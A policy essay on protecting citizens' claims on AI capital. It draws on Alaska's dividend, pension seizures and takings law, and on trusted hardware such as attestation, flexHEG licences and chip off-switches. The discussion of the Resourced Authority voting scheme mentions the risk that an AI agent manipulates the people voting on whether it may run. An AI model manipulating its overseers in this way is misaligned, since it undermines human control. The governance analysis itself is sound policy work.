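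A statute sets the dividend at 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, halved and divided among eligible residents. If the fund had earned $13 billion over five years, this formula would set aside $1.365 billion, or about $2,130 each for 640,000 people.

The state followed a formula of this kind for more than three decades. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but about $696 million. Three-quarters of all legislators could have overridden him, but they did not vote to do so. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid.

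A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued. Under the state constitution, the fund's income goes into the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should move automatically each year. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for one purpose in advance, and the court read the 1976 exception as covering money going into the fund but not money coming out. Unless voters amend the constitution again, the dividend must "compete for annual legislative funding" with every other state programme.

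The dividend therefore depended on a yearly budget decision, although it had looked like a statutory right. An Alaskan can sue if the legislature funds the dividend and officials wrongly refuse to send hers, but not to obtain the amount in the formula.

Payments since the veto have ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Some of these totals include separate energy relief. This year's payment is $1,200, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), made up of $200 in energy relief and a $1,000 dividend, the same dividend as last year. Sabbatini, a reporter at the Juneau Independent, notes that the 2025 payment was the lowest ever after inflation.

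Under the statutory formula, each recipient would have received about $3,800 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and $3,650 in 2026, according to the Alaska Governor's Office's *FY 2027 Budget at a Glance* (2025). Alaskans now receive a little over a quarter of that amount. Legislators can bargain over the amount every spring. In April the state House passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend by 21 votes to 19, according to *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (Smith, 2026). Budget records from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division indicate that the final cut to $1,000 saved the state about $318 million.

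### What popularity protected

Alaska is a partial test of whether voters will protect a payment most of them receive, since more than 600,000 of its roughly 740,000 people get the dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor who proposed the fund, hoped recipients would defend it against politicians. At first they did, and in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to balance the budget, even if the state paid dividends first.

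Alaska's dividend has survived, but its popularity has not kept it near the amount in the formula. One likely reason is that recipients also want schools and roads, and the state has no income tax, so a legislator who votes for a smaller dividend can tell them she has spared them a tax. People who needed the payment for rent would probably fight cuts harder, but a payment that large would also take up more of the budget and be more tempting to cut.

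A government that can cut a payment can also make it cheaper to buy out. *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend in exchange for a single payment of $10,000. In *A PFD proposal, not a mandate*, Walker and Hoffbeck answered critics by stressing that the change would need broad public support and the legislature's approval, and that the fund itself would remain intact. At a 5% return, $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 today, and $3,650 a year is worth $73,000. An offer of $10,000 is therefore poor for the smaller payment, at half its value, and much worse for the larger one, at about a seventh.

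Several politicians have tried to put the dividend in the state constitution. Governor Mike Dunleavy backed one such amendment in 2021 and proposed another in January 2026. Alaska has adopted neither. The Alaska Governor's Office estimated in *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* (2026) that the second would pay about $3,600 a year from 2028. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for the dividend, writes in *The Friday column* that Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a compromise that also raises new revenue.

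Keithley describes two ways to write such an amendment. One puts the formula in the constitution. The other, which a House committee took up as a working draft in 2022, requires legislators to pay the amount set by the formula in statute. The second is weaker because legislators could still change the formula, but they would have to do so openly instead of ignoring it each year.

### Social Security is not property

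Social Security is somewhat more secure than Alaska's dividend, because a pensioner is entitled to whatever the current statute gives her. The Supreme Court considered how much that entitlement protects her from a new statute in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and qualified for a pension in 1955. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, and stopped his pension under a law Congress had passed in 1954.

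Nestor argued that he had built up a property right during his working life, and a lower court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Harlan's majority opinion contrasted Social Security with a private annuity, whose payments rest on a contract and the premiums the buyer has paid. A worker's Social Security tax does not buy her pension in this way, because the benefit depends on her earnings record. Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the Social Security Act, including the provision that stops pensioners from signing their benefits over to lenders.

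The majority still barred Congress from cutting people off in a way that is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational justification. Congress can easily meet that standard. The majority thought it was enough that a pensioner living abroad would not spend his money in the American economy, whether or not Congress had that reason in mind.

The decision matters for Ana because Nestor lost his pension while other retired workers kept theirs. Even a payment that almost every voter wants to keep may be unsafe for someone the majority dislikes. Later cases gave recipients better protection against officials than against Congress. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped a person's welfare payments. A hearing would have helped Nestor only if officials had applied the law wrongly. The payments in Senator Sanders's bill would be exposed to Congress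 in the same way, since it would decide what people were owed.

### Three governments that took over pension accounts

A government could also take back an account in Ana's own name. In the 1990s Argentina, Hungary and Poland set up pension systems that put some or all of workers' compulsory contributions into individual accounts with private managers. All three governments later moved most of the money to the state.

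| | Argentina, 2008 | Hungary, 2010–11 | Poland, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount moved | Roughly $25–30 billion, nearly everything | About $14 billion, nearly everything | 153 billion zlotys (about $50 billion), just over half |
| Legal form | Accounts in funds that belonged to their members by statute | Accounts in mutual funds that members formally owned | Accounts in separate funds, closed to members until retirement |
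| What members received | A promise of an equal or better state pension | Credit towards a state pension, and any returns above inflation | An entry in the state's pension records |
| Result in court | Supreme Court refused to give a member his balance back | European Court of Human Rights dismissed a member's complaint | Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer |

Argentina's case is the most discouraging for anyone relying on legal title. The 1993 pension statute explicitly made the funds the property of the members, separate from that of the managers. But Congress abolished the system about a month after President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed doing so. The state acquired the funds' shares in more than 40 companies, and in 2011 it removed a rule that had capped its votes in each at 5%. If a government seized Ana's AI shares, it would likewise gain both her income and her votes.

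Hungary's government pressured members of private pension funds to return to the state system. It told about three million members that they would be moved back unless they declared by the end of January 2011 that they wanted to stay. Those who stayed would earn no further state pension. Only about 100,000 stayed. The government later dropped that penalty, but by then nearly everyone had moved. Because members formally had a choice, it was harder to argue that the state had confiscated anything. In *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered that the reform had left the complainant's pension rights essentially intact.

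Poland's transfer reduced its official debt by about 8% of national income, because the assets the government took were mostly its own bonds, which it then cancelled. It still owed people pensions, but future pensions do not count as official debt. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2015 that the money had come from compulsory contributions and served a public purpose, so it was not the members' private property.

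Each government promised members something in return for these sums, and a state pension may pay as much as a badly run private account. But members went from holding a claim on particular assets to holding a promise that a later legislature could revise, and the same change would put Ana back in Nestor's position.

These three cases show that a government can take over individual accounts, but not that this is typical. Chile, Mexico, Sweden and Australia also have large systems of individual accounts, and their governments have not taken them over. Hungary and Poland did not take voluntary savings. Money that people had chosen to save, and could usually withdraw, was harder to describe as part of the state's pension system.

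If the state gives Ana a claim, chooses what it is invested in and forbids her to sell it, her claim resembles a Polish pension account more than a share she bought herself. The sale ban protects her from buyers, but it might help a government persuade a court that the claim was never fully hers.

Germany takes a middle position. In 1980 its Federal Constitutional Court held that pension rights count as property if they rest substantially on a person's own contributions and help to secure that person's livelihood. The legislature may still adjust them in the public interest. Ana would have contributed nothing to a free claim on AI, so this protection may not cover it. She would be better off with shares transferred to her outright, like the SpaceX shares in Trump Accounts, because ownership of a share does not depend on who paid for it.

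### Money or the asset itself

Even if a court agrees that Ana's claim is private property, a government in the United States may take it for public use if it pays just compensation. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for private redevelopment. An owner who can sue for compensation generally cannot get an order stopping the seizure. Ana therefore has only what Calabresi and Melamed call liability-rule protection against the state.

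Fair compensation would be hard to work out because her claim to $5,000 a year was worth anywhere from about $85,800 to about $190,000, depending on how fast the payments grew. A court that chose the wrong forecast could award her less than half of what the claim was worth. Even the right price would replace only the income. She would still lose the leverage that came with the capital, which may have been the reason for giving it to her.

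Compensating everyone would be even harder. If the United States gave $400,000 of AI capital to each of 250 million adults and then took it all back, it would owe them $100 trillion, around three times what the country produces in a year. The government could pay only by issuing bonds or promising future payments, as governments did in the three pension takeovers. The duty to compensate would therefore be more useful for deterring the government from taking the capital than for repaying people afterward, and it would be useful only while the government obeyed its courts.

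Courts sometimes order a state to return the asset. Greece's military dictatorship gave private land near Marathon to the navy in 1967. In *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights in 1995 gave the government six months to return the land or pay its value. Land is still useful after 28 years, but a chip would have become obsolete long before then. An order to return the asset would help Ana only if it came within months or covered an equivalent amount of current computing power.

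A government can also let her keep her title and tax the income. A 90% tax on her $5,000 would leave her $500 a year, and American courts have almost never treated a general tax as a seizure of property. A constitutional right to the asset would protect little unless it also limited such taxes.

### The case for letting voters change their minds

There are arguments for letting a government take the claim back. The delegates who wrote Alaska's constitution called earmarked revenue "a fiscal evil" because it took spending decisions away from elected officials. They wanted officials to judge every programme on its merits each year. The majority in *Flemming* similarly argued that a programme meant to last indefinitely rests on economic forecasts that will turn out to be partly wrong, and that a legislature unable to revise it would be stuck with the errors.

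Alaska's budget partly supports this argument. Paying the full dividend under the formula in 2026 would have cost roughly $2.4 billion, nearly two-fifths of the $6.2 billion that legislators had available. The governor's proposal to pay it required drawing $1.5 billion from a savings account of about $3 billion. If the dividend had been a constitutional right, the state would have had to cut services, raise taxes or spend down its savings to pay it.

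Forecasts about AI are much less reliable than forecasts about oil. A country that guaranteed today's adults half of all AI income might find 20 years later that it had left too little for hospitals, defence or people born since. Thomas Jefferson argued more generally, in a 1789 letter to James Madison, that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation should bind the next.

This is a good argument against fixing the amount forever, but a much weaker one for letting a legislature do what Congress did to Nestor. Legislators have reason to be careful with a cut that applies to everyone, because it puts their own supporters at risk along with Ana. They risk almost nothing when they target a few thousand unpopular people, and Pettit's worry about arbitrary power is also mainly about targeted cuts. German pension law already separates general cuts from targeted ones to some extent, since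 legislators can adjust pensions but must justify the change as proportionate.

A constitutional right also depends on how hard the constitution is to change. Hungary's governing party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution without a referendum. In November 2010, while it was moving the pension assets, the party restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. The next year it adopted a new constitution. If AI made citizens less able to resist their government, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a written right would protect them only as far as judges and officials were willing to apply it.

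### Machines in another country

Many people's claims would cover machines abroad, because most countries have few large data centres. A court in Ana's country could fine an operator or seize its local property, but could not send officers into a foreign building. She would have to ask a court in the country where the machine is located to enforce the judgment. Courts in England and many other common-law countries have traditionally enforced foreign judgments only for fixed sums of money. Ana might therefore collect unpaid income but fail to enforce an order about what the machine should do.

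Keeping the machine abroad can protect her from her own government. After a revolution in 1958, Iraq's new rulers confiscated the property of the late King Faisal II, including assets held in New York. An American appeals court refused in 1965 to hand over the New York assets.

Holding an asset abroad does not protect it if the government can give orders to whoever manages it. Argentina's pension funds also held securities in New York, but the funds' managers were Argentine companies that had to obey Argentine law. The government's creditors persuaded an American judge to freeze the securities, hoping to use them to collect old debts. An appeals court lifted the freeze in 2009. Neither ruling would have returned the money to the savers.

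A claim on a machine abroad also exposes Ana to the government of the country where it is located. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), the Supreme Court declined to judge Cuba's seizure of sugar within Cuba, though Congress later narrowed that rule. An investment treaty might let Ana take the host government, but not her own, to arbitration. But a case can cost millions of dollars, far more than any one person's share of a data centre, so thousands of holders would have to bring it together.

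She could also lose access to the claim even if neither government disputed her ownership. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions blocked foreign shares that ordinary Russians had bought through Russian brokers, because the shares were held through European depositories. The investors still owned the shares, but many could not sell them or collect the dividends.

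## Enforcing claims with keys and trusted hardware

A court can help Ana only after the operator has refused to do what she asked, and a case may take years. With cryptography, a machine can check her authority before it runs a job, much as a cash machine checks a PIN before it pays out. Most of the components already exist. Engineers built them so that companies could rent computers from strangers without revealing their data, not to protect a bookkeeper like Ana who owns part of a data centre. Researchers have proposed extending them so that governments could check what their rivals do with AI chips.

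### What each component does

A digital signature proves whose key was used to sign an instruction. Ana would have a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. Her phone would calculate a signature from the private key and the exact wording of her instruction, and a computer at the data centre would check it against the public key. If anyone changed "run this job for one hour" to "ten hours", the check would fail. But a valid signature doesn't show that Ana gave the instruction freely, because she may have secretly sold the key or been forced to use it.

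Threshold signing requires several parties to agree. A group of five might accept an instruction only if at least three members sign it, so that a thief who steals one member's key cannot act for the group. Strictly, the term refers to members who each hold a piece of one key and produce a joint signature, but collecting three separate signatures has much the same effect. Suppose each of the five is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. The group could act 59% of the time if all five had to sign and 99% of the time if three were enough, but with the lower threshold any three members could overrule the other two.

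Remote attestation lets someone who cannot inspect a chip check what software it is running. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's recent AI chips. Each chip has a key fused into its silicon that identifies it as genuine. At startup, the chip loads only Nvidia-signed firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). It can then produce an attestation report, which Nvidia defines as a cryptographically signed set of measurements. These work like fingerprints of the chip's software and settings, and a remote user can compare them with the correct values to see whether the operator has loaded something else.

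Confidential computing hides a user's work from the operator of the computer it runs on. Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, which lets the operator read it. With confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area that the operator's software cannot read or change, and the AI chip encrypts the data it exchanges with the rest of the computer. Customers can request an attestation report and verify it before sending their data.

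The technology is still improving. Up to eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can work together inside one protected area, with encrypted links between them. The previous generation, which includes the H100, could also combine eight chips but left those links unencrypted.

### Privacy for customers

Nvidia promotes these features to organisations that want to train AI on personal data, use it with company secrets or protect a valuable model. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes three parties that the technology keeps apart: model owners, data owners and computing providers. Ana would fit none of these roles, because she would own part of a machine that one company ran and another rented.

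Every arrangement Nvidia currently documents protects the tenant, the customer using the machine. If a hospital rented Ana's chip, confidential computing would hide its patients' records from her as well as from the operator. The patients would want that, but Ana would know less about what her chip was doing. The protection is also temporary. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the keys protecting a tenant's data are destroyed when the session ends, which suits a rental but is unrelated to who owns the chip.

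### Verification for governments

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. FlexHEG's main purpose is to let countries that distrust each other make verifiable promises about AI, for example that neither is training a model above an agreed size.

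Under one proposal, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the AI chip's work without revealing the details. For instance, a country could prove that it had used less than a certain amount of computing power to train a model without disclosing the exact amount. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

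The guarantee processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. One possible rule is that the chip runs only while it has a valid operating licence, a signed permission with an expiry date. The expiry date matters because whoever has the chip controls which messages reach it and could block an order to stop. An authority that wanted a reliable off switch would therefore have to issue short-lived licences and decline to renew them when it wanted the chip to stop.

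Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how several governments could share control. In their basic version, every major state or bloc in a small group of approvers must sign each change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version. But if the approvers could not agree on new rules, every chip would lock down. To prevent this, a majority might be allowed to extend the old rules. Even then, with three approvers, any two could threaten to withhold the extension to extract concessions from the third.

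Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such a system could be abused, since a government that issued a separate licence for each device would gain substantial power over individual users. As one protection, chips could accept a licence from any of several major states, so that a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. Another protection is a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It would always allow certain kinds of computing, such as work on small groups of chips or with models that authorities had approved as safe. However, it would be hard to make users update this ruleset, so mistakes in it might be permanent.

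That bill of rights would protect whoever has the chip. If Ana's claim covered a chip in someone else's building, the operator's freedom to compute would be guaranteed, and Ana would still need a way to make the operator share the chip.

In 2025, FlexHEG was still a proposal. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers approaches ranging from software changes to components built into the chip. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible but expected that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. They hoped that American export rules would create early demand, because a January 2025 regulation required strong security at some foreign data centres. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the regulation.

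### The closest proposals for citizens

No published design appears to combine these components to enforce individual citizens' claims on AI capacity. Trammell and Ho come closest in purpose with their idea of giving people machines with kill switches. They write that people will need technological means of keeping control over production, and that these "won't come by default or for free". They do not say who would hold the keys, how the switch would work or what would happen if someone lost access to it.

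*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) is much more detailed, but it covers a different kind of right. Its system would let people affected by an AI agent decide, period by period, whether the agent may keep running. Each person would have an allowance of a special currency to spend on authorising the agent or stopping it. If the people on one side contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total.

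In one example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, 20 altogether, and one opponent contributes 36. Although the opponent contributes more, the supporters' weighted total is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and the opponent's is 6² = 36, so the agent may run if the margin of 64 is large enough. It needs a larger margin to start than to continue. The result becomes a signed licence for a limited amount of computing power. Stronger support increases that amount, up to a safety limit that support cannot raise.

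This would give Ana a say over an AI agent that affected her life, even if she owned none of the hardware, but it would not give her any income from the agent. Chandra and colleagues doubt that companies would adopt the system voluntarily, since it lets outsiders stop their products. They expect it to suit cooperatives, public bodies, laboratories' internal checks and companies that a regulator compels to use it. They exclude agents capable of catastrophic or irreversible harm, and think the main unsolved problem is the risk that an agent might manipulate the people voting on it.

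### What a signature cannot make an operator do

Suppose Ana signs an instruction to run a job and the operator ignores it. Her signature lets her prove what she asked for. If the operator's computer returned a signed receipt, she could also prove that the request arrived, and an attestation report might show that the chip was working at the time. These records would be strong evidence in court, but they would not have made the operator run her job.

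The operator controls the electricity, the repairs and the network. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Nvidia's protections do not cover an operator who disconnects the power or cuts off a tenant's network access, because software cannot prevent either. Ana might not be able to tell a deliberate refusal from a storm or a broken cable, because a chip without power cannot send a report.

A key can stop a machine more reliably than it can make one run. A chip designed to require a valid licence will stop when the licence expires, but no signature can make it run without electricity. A key could therefore give Ana at most a veto, and whether one person's veto among millions would matter is a political question.

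Operators could also escape the veto by using other chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that governments would have to track ordinary AI chips to keep people from getting around the system, and that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the extra hardware. An operator could also let citizens' chips wear out. If chips last about five years and nobody forces the operator to replace them with chips that carry the same claims, Ana's key could control nothing by 2032, even if it stayed secure.

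Proof is still useful, especially for keeping accounts. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could issue receipts for all the work a group of chips had done and confirm when chips were idle or offline. If Ana or an independent auditor got those receipts, the operator would find it much harder to pass off a busy chip as idle.

The receipts would not show whether she received a fair price. Petrie and colleagues write that the hardware cannot determine who really benefits from a computation. Suppose the operator rents her chip to its own sister company for $0.50 an hour when the market price is $2.50. The receipts would correctly show 8,000 hours of work in a year, but the chip's owners would have lost $16,000. Finding that loss would take an auditor with access to the contracts.

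Even a chip that obeyed Ana would be of little use without a good AI model. Petrie and colleagues describe a way for a developer to place an encrypted model on chips in another country, so the country could use it privately and the developer could not withdraw it. They intend this to reassure governments that fall behind in AI. It would also be useful to Ana, but a permanent right to one model would lose value as newer ones appeared, and the developer could refuse to supply those.

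### A machine at home

Many of these difficulties arise because someone else physically holds the machine. If Ana had a computer at home that could run AI models, she would not need a signature to make an operator obey her or an attestation report to learn whether the computer was on.

| What Ana needs | A device at home | A claim on a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to run her job | She does it herself | The operator |
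| Electricity | She pays a utility | The operator supplies it |
| Repairs and replacement | She arranges and pays for them | The operator, if the claim requires it |
| A network connection | Only to work for others or download software | For everything |
| An AI model | A downloaded copy keeps working | The operator or developer may withdraw it |
| Protection from seizure | Someone has to come and take the device | One order to the operator could affect every holder |

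Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. If Ana ran one on her own device, she could draft a letter to her landlord during an internet outage or after the developer went out of business. She would still depend on the device's manufacturer for security updates and on the utility for power. At 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, a device drawing 300 watts around the clock would cost about $450 a year to run.

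A home device would probably give Ana more independence but less income, because it cannot do the large jobs that a data centre can. She could use it to check a contract, but a company that needed thousands checked by morning would go to a data centre. The device would also run smaller models than the best commercial ones.

In a scheme like SPAN's, where homeowners host chips that serve outside customers, the household is the operator. Confidential computing would protect the customers from the household, which could turn the chips off but could not see or change the customers' work.

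If governments adopted flexHEG, home devices might face fewer restrictions than data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie argue that the enforcement hardware belongs only on specialised AI chips, not on personal communication devices, and think that consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. So a person who relied on a claim to data-centre chips would be more exposed to new rules about what they may compute than someone who used a device at home.

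### Trusting the operator and the chipmaker

Trusted hardware works best against people who have no physical access to the machine. Researchers with physical access have defeated some of it, and Nvidia's protections cover only basic physical attacks. A bank that rents chips from a large cloud company may reasonably accept this risk, because the cloud company would lose customers if it cheated. But Ana most needs protection from the operator, which has physical access to the machine. If the law ties her claim to one operator, she cannot take her business elsewhere.

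She would also have to trust the manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, points out that users of trusted hardware assume the maker built it as promised and kept no copy of the secret key. Nvidia also decides which firmware its chips will accept. A government with authority over Nvidia might order it to approve firmware that served the government's purposes. Trusted hardware would then be a weak defence against confiscation by a government, as happened to people's pension accounts in Argentina and Poland.

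No government would take a rival's word that its chips were secure, so Aarne and Petrie propose that outsiders be able to examine the whole design and that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in every thousand would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

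These checks would require inspectors in factories and laboratories that can take chips apart. No individual holder could provide these, so Ana would be relying on governments. They would be looking for violations of an arms agreement and might have little interest in whether an operator had followed her instructions.

### Lost keys

People lose keys, and nobody can replace a key that only its owner had. James Howells, a Welsh computer engineer, says that in 2013 he accidentally threw away a hard drive containing the key to about 8,000 bitcoins. He asked the High Court to order Newport's council to let him search its landfill or compensate him, but a judge dismissed the case in January 2025. The coins are still on Bitcoin's public record, but Bitcoin has no central authority that can issue him a new key.

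A national programme would have to expect people to lose their keys constantly. If 1% of 300 million holders did so each year, 3 million would need new keys annually. At that rate, about 39% of people would lose a key at least once over 50 years. Other holders would die, develop dementia, or flee a violent home without their phone.

Somebody must therefore be able to cancel an old key and recognise a new one, as a bank does when a customer forgets her password. But anyone who can give Ana a new key could also give it to someone else. If one government office has that power, its officials could take over her claim without breaking any cryptography. Requiring several independent bodies to agree would make this harder, but would also slow recovery for someone who needed her payment that week.

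Stricter checks would stop more thieves and also turn away more genuine holders, particularly those without documents or family to vouch for them. If Ana needed the key to collect her ordinary income, losing her phone might mean missing the rent, but otherwise a delay in replacing the key would be an inconvenience.

### A claim that outlasts its cryptography

A child who received a claim at birth might hold it for 80 years, which is a long time for a cryptographic method to stay secure. The US government adopted the DES encryption standard in 1977. By 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in less than three days, and the government withdrew the standard in 2005. If each standard lasted 28 years, as DES did, the holder would outlive two of them.

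AI may shorten these lifetimes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether any digital signature method is affected.

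Work on the remedy they recommend had already begun. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, has published standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods intended to withstand future quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

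Newer signature methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's models had found a way to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it yet. Its designers withdrew it the day after the report. NIST's adopted standards may last much longer, but nobody can guarantee that they will last until 2106.

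If the method behind Ana's signature failed, someone might be able to forge her instructions without stealing her key. Her old signatures would also become weaker evidence, because an operator could argue they were forged. Switching to a new method would protect future instructions, but it could not restore the secrecy of encrypted work that someone had already copied.

Moving holders to new keys would probably be harder than replacing the cryptography in the chips, since operators have to replace the chips every few years anyway. Suppose a country asked 300 million people to register new keys within a year and 5% did not respond. It would have to cut off 15 million people, keep accepting old keys it knew were weak, or let officials assign them new ones.

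Ana's right therefore cannot depend permanently on her having one secret key. The law would have to treat the key as a replaceable way of exercising a right that belongs to her as a person. Her claim would then survive a lost phone or broken cryptography, but registrars and courts would again decide who holds the claim.

### Security features in American law

The United States is considering requiring security features on AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export controls.

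The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require new technology on chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic inspections of a buyer's premises. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement. The strictest option would make chips signal their location, but Petrie and colleagues note that such measurements are usually accurate only to the country level.

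Industry accounts conflict on how difficult this would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

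In November the bill was one of three on chip security senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but they had not released the text, so it is uncertain whether the Chip Security Act is included and in what form.

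The committee's version would apply to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so a chip that stayed in an American data centre would not need the feature. If a chip abroad left the country where it was supposed to be, the Commerce Department might find out, but Ana would not learn who was using it or gain any power to stop them.

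## Whether millions of small holders can direct anything

Even if the law protects Ana's claim and the operator obeys its owners' instructions, she owns only a tiny part of the machines, and her wishes count only when added to those of millions of other owners. Whether she has any control depends on how many of these owners take part in decisions and who acts for the rest.

### Why small shareholders seldom vote

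In the example near the start, 100 million people shared half the votes in an AI company equally. Suppose Ana owns one two-hundred-millionth of the company, and its shareholders have to vote on a merger. If the right decision would make the company worth $1 billion more, it is worth $5 to her. To find out which decision is right, she might have to read a 200-page document. Even then, reading it would earn her the $5 only if her vote decided the result.

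Political scientists write a person's net benefit from voting as U = PB − C + D. P is the chance that her vote decides the result, B is what she gains if her side wins, C is the trouble of taking part, and D is any satisfaction she gets from voting itself. She votes if U is above zero. For Ana, P multiplied by B is close to zero, so she will vote only if the satisfaction outweighs the trouble.

Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, studied retail voting at nearly all American shareholder meetings from 2015 to 2017. Their data covered 46 million accounts belonging to retail shareholders, people who invest for themselves. On average, 11% of a company's retail accounts voted at a meeting. Those accounts held 32% of the retail shares, because larger holders voted more. Turnout was 3% among the fifth of accounts with the least money and 15%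 among the fifth with the most.

The median account owned 0.13 millionths of a company. Ana's holding in the example is 26 times smaller, so turnout among people like her might be lower still. But her claim might provide most of her income, while many of these accounts held a few hundred dollars. Brav and colleagues found that people voted more when more was at stake, for instance at companies performing badly. Retail shareholders voted 46% of their shares on mergers and acquisitions.

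If no small shareholders had voted, 161 of the contested proposals in the study would have gone the other way. Removing the votes of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest asset managers, would have changed a similar number of results. So small shareholders can influence a company even if most of them don't vote, but the influence belongs mainly to the wealthier minority who do.

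Retail shareholders who voted against management were more likely to sell their shares afterwards. A ban on selling or exchanging claims would leave Ana with only her vote.

### Leaving the vote to an asset manager

Most people who own shares through a fund leave the voting to the fund's manager. American funds that have to report their votes are in effect required to cast them, which solves the turnout problem. But the manager may not vote as the fund's investors would. In Brav and colleagues' data, small retail accounts supported environmental and social proposals more often than institutions did, while large retail accounts supported them less often.

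Managers also rely on proxy advisers, firms that sell recommendations on how to vote. The most influential is ISS. Shareholder proposals that ISS supported received 36% of all votes cast, while those it opposed received 8%. Among retail shareholders, the figures were 17% and 14%. ISS's recommendations may reflect what managers already want, so these figures don't prove that managers simply obey it. But if Ana's money were in such a fund, her manager might choose how to vote with help from a firm she had never heard of.

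Some of the largest fund companies are looking at pass-through voting, which hands votes back to their investors, according to Broadridge's *Dear Board*. It would let Ana overrule her fund manager on an issue she cared about, but she would have as little reason to study the other issues as any other small shareholder.

### Norway's fund as one large shareholder

Norway avoids this problem by having one institution own and vote the shares. Its sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2.2 trillion, or roughly $390,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. If the fund were entirely in shares and Norway divided it equally among them, each person would have about $54 in each of some 7,200 companies, and few would read a company's annual report to protect so small a stake.

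The fund votes on about 110,000 resolutions a year, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Voting is one of our most important means of influence*. A citizen who spent one minute on each would need more than 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work. The fund employs specialists for this work. It publishes its voting intentions five days before each meeting and explains every vote against a board's recommendation, so any small shareholder who trusts the fund can copy its votes for free.

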